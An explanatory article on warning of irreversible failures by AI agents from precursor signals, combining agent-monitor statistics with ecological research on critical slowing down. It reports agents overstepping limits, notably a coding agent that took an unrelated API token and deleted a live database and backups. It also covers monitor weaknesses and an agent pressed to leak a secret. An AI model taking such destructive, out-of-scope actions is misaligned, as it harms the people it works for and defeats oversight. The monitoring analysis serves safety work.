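# Predicting an AI agent's approach to catastrophe from precursor signals

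## What would count as a warning of an unseen catastrophe?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as a program that steers a robot arm or a language model that runs commands on a company's servers. A monitor is a process that watches an agent, or any other system, and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. If a failure can't be repaired, the alarm helps only if it comes before the failure. Engineers usually build monitors from records of past failures, so it is harder to warn of an irreversible failure of a kind that isn't in those records. Researchers in three fields have worked on versions of that problem: the study of ecosystems and climates that recover more slowly before they collapse, the forecasting of earthquakes and eruptions, and machine-learning research on unfamiliar inputs and on failure prediction.

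### An agent a few steps from a deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. This required an API token, a key that lets a program control an online service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete anything the company kept with its hosting provider,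 Railway. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

If the sequence stops while the agent is still looking through unrelated files for a key, nothing has been lost yet. The search may be a precursor, meaning a measurable change that tends to come before a failure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes almost the same behaviour from the company's incident log, in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic's monitor blocks this behaviour. Whether it is a precursor depends on how often such searches lead to damage and how often they don't, and neither account gives those counts.

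From here on, a catastrophe means a failure of any scale that nobody can repair afterwards. By that definition PocketOS had a near miss, because Railway recovered its deleted database. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, reports the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) includes Crane's confirmation of it on 27 April. For most of the time between the deletion and the recovery, Crane believed that three months of data were gone.

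The point of no return is the moment after which no available action prevents the failure. Lead time is the time between an alarm and that moment, though some studies measure it up to the failure itself. Both depend on the agent's surroundings as much as on the agent. Until that week, a customer who deleted a Railway volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. A Railway employee had explained the difference to another customer in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, about a deletion on 13 April. After the PocketOS case Railway gave both routes the 48 hours, with the aim, in Abdelwahab's words, of putting the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". Going by the interface alone, an alarm at the moment of the delete request had a lead time of zero before the change and has two days now. The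 monitor need not have improved at all. (For some robots, researchers have located the point of no return by experiment. For agents that use software it mostly depends on what the software lets people undo.)

### Three senses of "never seen"

The PocketOS deletion was a new instance of a known kind of failure. The AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, had already deleted a live database against instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites that incident as a reason to measure more than average success. More instances have followed. In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s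 entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported loss of a finished season of television. A monitor with a rule about destructive commands on live systems has a fair chance of catching all of these.

A kind of failure is new to a monitor if it has happened somewhere but is missing from the examples or rules behind that monitor. For a monitor trained only on deletions, an agent publishing a confidential report on a public site is a new kind of failure. Because newness depends on the monitor, researchers can test for it by leaving one kind of failure out of the training data and checking whether the monitor still raises an alarm.

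Researchers cannot run a held-out test on a kind of failure that has never happened, because there are no examples to hold back. Nobody knows how often such a failure would occur, and any claimed hit rate is extrapolated from other failures. Success at predicting the kinds that researchers held back is evidence about an unprecedented kind only to the extent that the two are similar, and nobody can check that similarity in advance. Much of the disagreement about unseen catastrophes is about how far to trust this extrapolation.

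### Detecting and predicting

Detecting a failure means recognising one that has already begun, whereas predicting it means raising the alarm while the outcome can still change. Evaluations can easily confuse the two. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers there re-examined a tool meant to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed to respond to the tests and treatments that doctors order once they already suspect sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the tool gave higher risk scores to just 53% of the patients who developed sepsis, close to the 50% expected by chance.

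The lead time needed depends on the response. Anthropic's monitor checks each risky action after the agent proposes it and before the computer carries it out, and blocks it automatically, so a moment's warning is enough. A person who has to open a laptop, read a log and decide what to do needs minutes at least. An alarm that comes early enough to count as a prediction for the automatic block may therefore be only a detection for a person.

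It also matters whether the monitor predicts task failure or irreversible harm. An agent that formats a table wrongly has failed its task, but someone can fix the table. An agent can also complete its task and destroy something in the process. Rabanser and colleagues object to average success rates because these rates count harmless errors and deleted files the same way. A monitor that predicts task failure well may therefore not predict irreversible harm, and a monitor that detects unusual behaviour may not predict either.

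### What the usual scores measure

A failing case counts as a hit if the monitor raises an alarm and a miss if it doesn't. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the monitor raises an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by the failure. People often confuse these last two. A false-alarm rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of alarms are true, because the rate is a share of harmless cases, not of alarms.

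All of these measures depend on where the operator sets the threshold. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a monitor scores a random failing run above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a monitor gives two failing runs the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless runs the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failing run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor raises three alarms, two of them true, so its precision is 67%.

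AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are. If there were a thousand times as many harmless runs, with the same mix of scores, the monitor would still rank five pairs in six correctly, so the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the monitor would raise 1,000 false alarms along with its two true ones, and precision would drop to 0.2%.

AUROC also ignores timing, so a score counts the same whether it was read an hour before a deletion or a minute after it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, scored the records of finished sessions to find agents that an attacker had taken over, and one of their detectors reached an AUROC of 0.879. They say explicitly that this is an audit after the fact, so even a detector with a perfect AUROC could not have prevented any harm in those sessions.

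An AUROC for prediction can therefore mislead readers unless its horizon is stated. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. A simple classifier used the second agent's internal activity just before each output to predict leaks. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one model when predicting whether the next output would leak the secret. It was only modestly accurate at predicting whether a leak would come in the current round or the next, and weak at predicting whether the episode would ever end in one.

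AUROC can rank the less useful of two monitors higher, because it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), changing the training objective lowered a monitor's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the working threshold the changed monitor caught more failures (81% against 78%) with fewer false alarms (6.7% against 8.7%). A similar change aimed at a stricter threshold lowered the hit rate, so the result shows that AUROC and performance at a working threshold can disagree, but not that such changes reliably improve a monitor.

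### The base rate

Take an agent for which one run in 100,000 ends in catastrophe, and a monitor that catches 90% of those runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million runs then come out like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

About one alarm in 1,100 is true. In general, if p is the share of runs that are catastrophic, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

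precision = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

For half the alarms to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which gives f = p·h / (1 − p). With the numbers above, that is a false-alarm rate of about 9 in a million, some 1,100 times lower than the monitor's original 1%. Raising the hit rate hardly helps. A monitor that caught all ten catastrophes with the same 1% false-alarm rate would still be right only once in about 1,000 alarms.

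One in 100,000 is an invented figure, but it isn't extreme. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Axelsson worked out the same arithmetic in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, for a small computer network with two break-ins a day among a million log records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

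Test sets tend to hide the problem because researchers include many failures in them. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. When they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, their detector with the AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. If half the sessions were attacks, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 0.80. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for its failure detector and attributes this to the high share of failures in its data, where 144 of the 165 runs had failed.

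Anthropic has published figures for a monitor in everyday use, and its false-alarm rate is far above 9 in a million. On 10,000 real actions by coding agents, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and it missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. Its fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% but raised false alarms on 8.5% of harmless actions. These rates are per action, and a run contains many actions. If false alarms were independent, a harmless run with 100 reviewed actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one. Raghav found the same effect: with a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless outputs, halting on any alarm would have stopped most harmless episodes. Even confirming a rate of 9 in a million takes a lot of testing, since a monitor that good would usually raise no false alarms in 10,000 harmless runs.

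Whether so many false alarms matter depends on how much disruption each one causes. At Anthropic, an agent whose action is blocked usually has to make only one more attempt by another path, and an alarm that is nearly always wrong can be worth acting on when the response does little harm compared with the loss. But Axelsson suspected that human operators would learn to ignore a system if half its alarms were false, although he had no experiments from computer security to cite. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports something close to such an experiment. The company had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's commands, and slipped one plainly dangerous command into each session. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after fifty or more harmless requests. This decline is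 what Axelsson expected, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings, because Anthropic was making the case for its automatic monitor and the testers were not guarding their own data.

### Two routes that need no past catastrophe

Axelsson distinguished signature detection, which looks for behaviour already judged to be bad, from anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect. Signatures, and monitors trained on examples of failure, are well suited to detecting new instances of a known kind of failure. A warning of an unprecedented catastrophe has to rely on a sign that does not depend on what the catastrophe will look like. There are two candidates for such a sign in the research literature.

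One possible warning is a general sign of lost stability. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, which researchers call critical slowing down. A monitor can look for this by comparing a system with its own past, so it needs no record of earlier collapses. In an agent, the counterpart might be taking more and more steps to get back on course after each small error. Crane's account of the PocketOS run contains one mismatch, one search and one request, with no obvious slowing of this kind.

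The other is a sign of unfamiliarity, a broader form of Axelsson's anomaly detection. The monitor needs only records of normal operation, which are plentiful, and raises an alarm when a situation or an action departs from them. A search for keys in unrelated files might well have stood out, but so would much harmless improvisation, which would add false alarms. An agent can also reach a catastrophe through familiar steps. Deleting a volume is a routine command, and Railway's servers carried out the agent's request as they would have for any ordinary script.

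## Why do some systems recover more slowly before they collapse?

A ball at the bottom of a valley filled with something as thick as honey rolls back after a small push without overshooting. If the valley slowly becomes shallower, the gentler slope takes longer to bring the ball back from the same push. Once the valley is flat, the ball rolls away and settles somewhere else. The flattening causes both the slower returns and the final loss. A collapse with another cause may happen without any slowing.

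The ball's position stands for the state of a system, such as the number of fish in a lake. The valley's shape depends on outside conditions, such as how many boats are fishing there. The valley disappears at a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the system moves abruptly to a different state.

### The vanishing valley in numbers

The simplest equation with such a threshold is

dx/dt = −(x² + μ)

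where x is the state and μ stands for the slowly changing conditions. The system rests where the right-hand side is zero. For negative μ this happens at two places, √(−μ) and −√(−μ). Near √(−μ), a state that is slightly too high falls and one that is slightly too low rises, so this is the valley bottom. Near −√(−μ) every deviation grows, so this is a hilltop, and a state that drops below it keeps falling. As μ rises towards zero the valley bottom and the hilltop approach each other, and at zero they merge. Above zero there is no resting place at all. Mathematicians call this merger a fold bifurcation.

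Writing x as √(−μ) + y, where y is a small deviation from the valley bottom, gives dy/dt = −2√(−μ)·y − y². When y is small, the y² term is negligible, so the deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−κt), where κ = 2√(−μ) is the recovery rate. This rate falls to zero at μ = 0, where the valley disappears.

| μ | Recovery rate κ | Time to halve a small deviation | Height of the hill above the valley |
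|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1.33 |
| −0.5 | 1.41 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| −0.1 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.042 |
| −0.01 | 0.20 | 3.47 | 0.0013 |

The recovery rate falls with the square root of the distance to the threshold, so most of the slowing comes late. Halfway from −1 to the threshold, the rate is still 71% of its starting value. The hill that keeps the ball in place shrinks much sooner, to 35% of its starting height at the halfway point and 3% nine-tenths of the way.

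### From slow recovery to larger, longer fluctuations

Ecologists can seldom push a whole ecosystem and time its return, but weather and other disturbances push it all the time. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, give the usual approximation, which adds random pushes to the recovery just described:

dy = −κy dt + σ dW

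Here σ is the strength of the pushes and dW is a random amount, independent of all earlier ones. Suppose someone takes readings at intervals of Δt. Between two readings a fraction e^(−κΔt) of any deviation survives, and the rest of the new reading is fresh noise. The correlation between successive readings, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore

e^(−κΔt)

The variance (the average squared deviation) settles where the noise adds as much as recovery removes. Noise adds σ² per unit of time and recovery removes 2κ times the variance, which gives

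variance = σ² / 2κ

If κ falls from 1 to 0.1 and the readings are one time unit apart, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold. Statistics that researchers use in this way to detect critical slowing down are called early-warning signals. It helps to have two of them because a run of stormy years raises σ, and therefore the variance, but doesn't change the autocorrelation.

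The variance becomes harder to estimate as the system approaches the threshold, because successive readings become more correlated. A set of 100 readings gives about the same precision as 76 independent ones when the recovery rate κ is 1, but only about the same as 10 when κ is 0.1.

### Finding the signal in a single record

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, applied the usual procedure to a simulated pasture. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the vegetation collapsed at about step 970. They subtracted a smoothed curve from the record to isolate the fluctuations around the long-term trend. They then slid a window of 485 readings along the record and computed the autocorrelation and standard deviation (the square root of the variance) at each position. They measured the trend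 in each with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of values and equals 1 if the later one is always higher and −1 if it is always lower. To see how often chance alone produced an equally strong trend, they generated 1,000 artificial records with similar fluctuations but no approaching threshold.

Autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.94, a trend that would occur by chance in at most one in a thousand records. The standard deviation also rose, but a trend like that would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so it missed the conventional 5% cutoff even though the record ended in collapse.

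Each step involves a choice that can change the result. When Dakos and colleagues smoothed the record too closely, the smoothed curve followed the fluctuations they wanted to measure, and subtracting it removed them. At some of these settings the standard deviation appeared to fall. A longer window gives steadier estimates but mixes old conditions with new ones. Readings can also be too far apart. At intervals of 50 time units, the autocorrelation in the example above would still be below 0.01 when κ had dropped to 0.1. Filling gaps in a record by interpolation adds correlation that the system never had.

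Dakos and colleagues also knew when the collapse came, and ended the record just before it. Anyone running a live monitor has to set its window, smoothing and alarm threshold in advance. The monitor also repeats the trend test with every new reading, so false alarms add up, as they do over an agent's many actions.

### Experiments on living systems

In the most complete laboratory test, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew budding yeast on sugar that the cells break down outside themselves. Cells benefit from sugar their neighbours have broken down, so a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day the researchers moved a small part of each population, for example 1 part in 750, to fresh liquid and discarded the rest. A higher dilution factor means that a smaller part is moved, which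 raises the effective death rate. The researchers started populations at many densities under eight dilution factors to locate both the stable density and the critical density below which a population dies out. The two densities moved closer together as the dilution factor rose, as expected before a fold.

To measure the warning signals, the experimenters followed at least 46 replicate yeast populations at each dilution factor for five days. The fluctuations grew clearly from a dilution factor of about 1,000, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) eventually rose more than fourfold. Above 1,200, the typical duration of a fluctuation rose from under two days to more than a week, which corresponds to the recovery rate κ falling from above 0.5 to below 0.15 per day. The populations collapsed at a higher dilution factor. *Rate of recovery from perturbations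 as a means to forecast future stability* reports a later experiment in which the yeast survived at 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and the threshold estimated from a fitted model was about 1,505.

The yeast results are strong evidence that the effect is real, but they don't show how long before a collapse the warning appears. Dai and colleagues held each population at a fixed dilution factor, so the distance between the first signal and the threshold is measured in dilution factor, not days. They also computed the statistics across dozens of copies of the same system, which someone watching a single lake does not have. Other researchers had proposed skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, as another warning signal, but it showed no systematic change.

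In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) grew cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, under increasingly strong light. Too much light inhibits their growth, but a dense population shades itself, so above a critical light level the population loses its protection and collapses. Over a wide range of conditions, the cyanobacteria recovered more slowly from small disturbances as they neared that level, and the autocorrelation of their natural fluctuations rose. Veraart and colleagues concluded that random variation rules out predicting when a collapse will come, but that the signals could rank systems from resilient to fragile. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* found that light-stressed cyanobacteria show hysteresis, meaning that restoring the conditions from just before the collapse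 does not restore the population.

Carpenter and colleagues took the idea outdoors in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Over three years they gradually added top predators to a lake to destabilise its food web, while monitoring an adjacent lake that they left alone. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. By then the reorganisation was already under way, so part of that year may be detection and not prediction. The comparison lake makes it less likely that weather caused the signals, but this was still one treated lake, and the researchers knew what change to expect because they were causing it. (Long-term records of lakes and climate that nobody manipulated are a harder test.)

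Disturbing a system and measuring its recovery may work better than waiting for natural fluctuations. In *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, researchers used aerial images and transplanted vegetation to measure regrowth in European and North American marshes. Recovery took longer where flooding put more stress on the plants, and measuring recovery directly was more informative than using the indirect statistics of variance and autocorrelation. Direct measurement requires causing damage or waiting for it to occur, then observing the system until it recovers.

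### Collapses that come without slowing

In theory, there is a warning before a collapse when conditions approach a threshold slowly enough for the system to adjust as they change. Researchers call this kind of collapse bifurcation-induced tipping.

In noise-induced tipping, a chance shock throws the ball over the hill while the valley is still there. If the valley stays the same, so does κ, and neither statistic shows a trend. Shocks also make many systems that are approaching a threshold collapse before they reach it. For weak noise, a standard approximation gives the average wait before random pushes carry the ball over a hill of height H as (2π/κ)·e^(2H/σ²). With σ = 0.5 and the hills in the table above, the average wait falls from about 135,000 time units at μ = −1 to about 190 at μ = −0.5, while the recovery rate drops by less than a third.

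In the yeast experiment, Dai and colleagues exposed some populations to a day of strong salt. Those at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors, up to 825, died out. The populations' natural fluctuations did not begin to grow substantially until the dilution factor reached about 1,000. A population could therefore be too fragile to survive such a shock while its warning signals had barely changed.

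Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to follow. Suppose the valley keeps its shape but slides uphill in x at speed r, with the hilltop following behind. If z is the ball's position relative to the moving landscape, then

dz/dt = −(z² + μ + r)

This is the fold equation with μ + r in place of μ. With μ = −1, the ball trails behind the valley bottom but keeps up at any speed below 1. At higher speeds the hilltop overtakes it, even though the valley never became shallower. If the speed increases slowly, the ball's recovery slows detectably. If the speed jumps from zero to 1.5, the recovery rate stays at 2 until the jump, so there is no slowing to detect beforehand. Van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, found similar behaviour in a model of cyanobacteria with realistic settings, where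 the same total change in conditions could destroy the population if it came fast but not if it came slowly.

How fast conditions change also matters when a true threshold lies ahead. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, simulated thousands of approaches to a fold, along with controls in which conditions stayed the same. With the best choice of window, the sliding-window signals separated the two groups only if the system responded at least about ten times faster than conditions changed, and with a poor choice it had to respond more than a hundred times faster. They roughly estimate that the Amazon rainforest takes one to four times as long to respond as the climate takes to change, which is far too slow to meet either requirement.

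Clarke and colleagues had more success comparing many places at the same moment, much as Dai and colleagues compared replicate populations. These spatial signals still had some predictive skill when the system changed about as fast as its conditions. But they failed when neighbouring places influenced each other so strongly that the whole area changed together, because the places were then no longer separate samples.

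Conditions can also jump across the threshold. If μ goes from −1 to 0.1 overnight, all the readings before the jump are those of a healthy system. The PocketOS deletion, which took a single request, resembles this case more than a slow approach. The system may still be recoverable after a jump, however. At μ = 0.1, the ball takes about 8 time units to slide from its old resting place at 1 to the old hilltop at −1. If someone restores the earlier conditions within that time, the ball rolls back. A jump to μ = 1 leaves only about 1.6 time units. A monitor that gave no warning beforehand may therefore still be useful if it detects the jump quickly and someone can reverse it.

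Recovery can also get faster before a transition. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews work on this effect, called "critical speeding up". It can happen when changing conditions narrow the valley instead of flattening it. Variance and autocorrelation then fall as the danger grows, so a monitor designed to detect a rise would wrongly indicate that the system was becoming safer.

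### Signals without a collapse

Slow recovery is evidence that the force restoring a system has weakened, but by itself it doesn't show whether the system will collapse suddenly or decline gradually. In a population that follows dx/dt = x(r − x), where r is the growth rate, the stable size and the recovery rate both equal r. As r falls to zero, the population recovers more and more slowly, just as it would before a fold, but it shrinks smoothly to zero instead of dropping suddenly. Dai and colleagues suspected that an earlier, well-known experiment on water fleas had recorded warning signals before this more gradual kind of transition.

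The procedure itself can also produce false alarms. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated twelve simple growth and decay curves with no tipping point, each with two types of noise. In 11 of the 24 cases, the standard deviation and the autocorrelation both rose clearly, which an analyst would normally read as a warning.

We can see the reason in one of their curves, which grows with the square of time over 10,000 steps. In the first 500-step window, the curve is almost flat, and the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the last window, the curve climbs by about 0.1. This climb alone triples the standard deviation and raises the autocorrelation from near 0 to about 0.9, although the noise is the same throughout and nothing has slowed.

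When Jäger and Füllsack subtracted the trend first, all 11 false alarms disappeared with each of the three methods they used. Rescaling the data did not help. They left open whether detrending also removes genuine signals, but a pasture simulation by Dakos and colleagues suggests that it can if the fitted trend follows the data too closely. An analyst who fits the trend more closely to avoid false alarms therefore risks more misses. Detrended data can also produce false alarms. When Clarke and colleagues moved conditions steadily away from the threshold, their detrended sliding-window signals still produced some, and more than the spatial signals did.

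Another difficulty is that many systems never rest near a fixed state, because seasons or other cycles drive them back and forth. Suerhoff and colleagues studied a model that jumps between two valleys once every half-cycle, as long as the driving force is strong enough. They wanted to predict when the jumping would stop. One possible warning sign is the fraction of a small deviation that survives a full cycle, which should approach 1 as the cycle loses stability. But when the cycle is slow, the system spends so long recovering within each cycle that this fraction stays close to zero even shortly before the jumps stop, and noise hides any change in it.

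Suerhoff and colleagues got better predictions by computing variance and autocorrelation separately for the stretches between jumps, and better still by using the timing of the jumps. As the driving force weakens, the point at which the system can jump comes later in the cycle. At a strength of 1, that point comes 48 degrees before the force peaks in a 360-degree cycle, and at 0.72, only 22 degrees before. Below 2/3, the system never reaches it. The jumps therefore drift towards the peak, and their timing becomes more scattered. Jump timing was the strongest predictor they tested, but they could construct it only because they knew how the model jumps and what its failure would look like. Researchers usually lack that knowledge for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

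## How well have slowing-down signals worked on lakes and the climate?

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually look for slowing-down signals in records of systems that have already collapsed, checking whether variance and autocorrelation rose in the years before the collapse. A rise looks like a success for the method, but choosing records this way makes such successes too easy to find.

### Studying only the systems that collapsed

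*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) named this mistake after one made in court. A prosecution expert in California had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting a victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who fitted it. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. Among millions of people, several may fit such a description, so someone who fits it may well be innocent, even though any one innocent person is very unlikely to fit.

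A stable system very rarely collapses by pure chance, but a researcher who searches history for collapses will pick out exactly those rare cases, and they tend to look as if a warning came first. Suppose the readings from a stable system are independent and scatter around zero with a variance of 1. Very rarely, chance produces the run −1, −2, −3, −4, and the last value tips the system into collapse. In the final 20 readings, the 16 ordinary ones add about 16 to the sum of squares and the last four add 30. This raises both warning signals, the variance from 1 to about 2.3 and the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0 to about 0.4, even though the system had not become any less stable before it collapsed.

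Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population whose members are born and die at random. With their settings, the population hovers around 504 and dies out if it falls below about 250. They kept conditions constant, so there was no approaching threshold to detect, but the population still collapsed in 266 of 1,000 long runs. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise just before these collapses, and many of the trends were much stronger than those in a random sample of runs. A second model with a different structure showed the same bias toward rising trends before a collapse.

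Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as correct warnings, even though the populations did collapse. At the time of each supposed forecast, the population was still being pulled strongly back towards its resting place and would probably have recovered. The statistics rose because they included readings from the start of the collapse itself. Their 2013 paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, extended the argument by showing that large excursions produced the same rise in variance whether or not a collapse followed.

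Cutting each record off before the fall begins would remove the bias, but choosing where to cut requires knowing the system's equilibrium, and cutting too early also removes genuine signals. Fitting a model of an approaching fold bifurcation worked better in their simulations. It detected no approaching threshold in any of the 266 collapses, though they warn that it may not be immune to the bias. The more general remedy is to include systems that did not collapse, as experiments on many yeast populations do.

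### Nine lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, applied this remedy to plankton records from nine lakes in Japan, Israel, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. They first looked for lakes that had gone through a critical transition, meaning a jump at a fold. They required a break in plankton numbers over time, a matching break when they plotted the numbers against temperature and nutrients, and two distinct clusters of values. Four communities met these conditions: the animal plankton of Lakes Kasumigaura and Monona, and the plant plankton of Lakes Kinneret and Washington. Other lakes had changed abruptly, but without the matching break. The researchers call their classification a best guess, because only experiments or a model of the lake could confirm the mechanism.

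This gave them 44 series from communities heading for a critical transition and 242 from communities that were not. They cut off the transitioning records before the jump and tested five families of methods. Two used the fixed-length rolling window described earlier, either on one plankton genus at a time or on several combined. Two used an expanding window, which adds each new reading to all the earlier ones, and raised an alarm when a signal stayed well above its own past average. The fifth was EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated series with and without transitions.

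Combthe signals in an expanding window worked best, classifying 59% of monthly cases correctly (95% interval 38% to 77%) and 71% of yearly cases (47% to 87%). Both intervals include 50%, so even the best family of methods was not clearly better than chance. The classic method, a rolling window on one genus, classified only 29% of yearly cases correctly. These are best-case figures, because O’Brien and colleagues chose the smoothing and seasonal corrections that gave each family the most hits on the transitioning lakes. The intervals are wide partly because all the transitions come from four communities, and a method that combines genera gives only one result per community.

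Overall accuracy can also mislead when most cases are harmless. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 242 of the 286 series, or 85%. Hit and false-alarm rates are more informative. The most consistent single indicator caught 62% of transitions in monthly data and 70% in yearly data, but it raised false alarms on about half of the other series.

EWSNet's results depended almost entirely on whether the researchers rescaled the data to a standard range. The last column below applies its hit and false-alarm rates to the lakes' mix of series, 15% of which were heading for a transition.

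| EWSNet version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, monthly | 92% | 80% | 17% |
| Unscaled, yearly | 88% | 94% | 15% |
| Scaled, monthly | 12% | 23% | 9% |
| Scaled, yearly | 8% | 3% | 33% |

The unscaled network raised an alarm on nearly everything, so its alarms carried almost no information, even though its 92% would look impressive in a study of collapses alone. After an alarm from the scaled network on monthly data, a transition was less likely than before. Three of EWSNet's developers co-wrote the lake study, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the poor result. The team did not tune the network to each lake, which its developers recommend, because they wanted to know whether it worked generically. Tuning requires realistic simulations of the lake, and O'Brien and colleagues ask whether the network would then add anything to the model that produced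 them.

Most of the abrupt changes in these lakes were not critical transitions, so the theory gave no reason to expect a warning before them. That distinction doesn't help someone watching a lake, who can't know in advance which kind of change is coming. The signals were also unreliable before the four changes that were critical transitions. In theory, some species show slowing much more clearly than others, but picking the right ones takes a model that most lake managers don't have.

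### Bee colonies that survived

In a smaller study with a better control group, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside ten beehives in northern Italy. Five colonies had a heavy infestation of parasitic mites and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived.

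Variance and autocorrelation often rose before the collapses, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in the surviving colonies. The AUROC was 0.53 for variance and 0.38 for autocorrelation. With daily averages, it was 0.32 and 0.48, respectively. Average temperature, which is not a slowing-down signal, had the highest AUROC, at 0.66. With five colonies in each group, there are only 25 pairs to compare, so none of these figures is precise.

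The researchers also tried an alarm based on a persistent trend in average temperature, using the threshold that best separated the collapsing colonies from the survivors in these same ten hives. On the 20-minute data, the alarm eventually went off in all ten. On daily averages, it went off in three of the collapsing colonies and all five survivors, since hives cool in autumn whether or not the bees are dying.

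Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony approaching collapse. In a year of data, they found no signal that stayed significant, however often they sampled. With a record of 10,000 days, the signals became significant after about 1,600 days, far too late for a colony that mites can kill within a year or two. In their models, the colony shrinks gradually to zero instead of collapsing abruptly at a fold bifurcation, which may explain why a simple measure of the colony's condition worked at least as well as the slowing-down statistics.

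### An ocean current that nobody has seen collapse

The most prominent forecast based on slowing-down signals concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. In many models, the circulation has a second, much weaker state. A switch to that state would change the climate around the North Atlantic and shift tropical rain belts south. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004 and have never recorded a collapse.

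Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, needed a longer record, so they used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. They took the temperature south of Greenland and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming. Variance and autocorrelation in this record have been above their earlier range since about 1970. (Each value comes from a 50-year window and belongs to the middle year, so nobody could have computed the 1970 value before 1995.)

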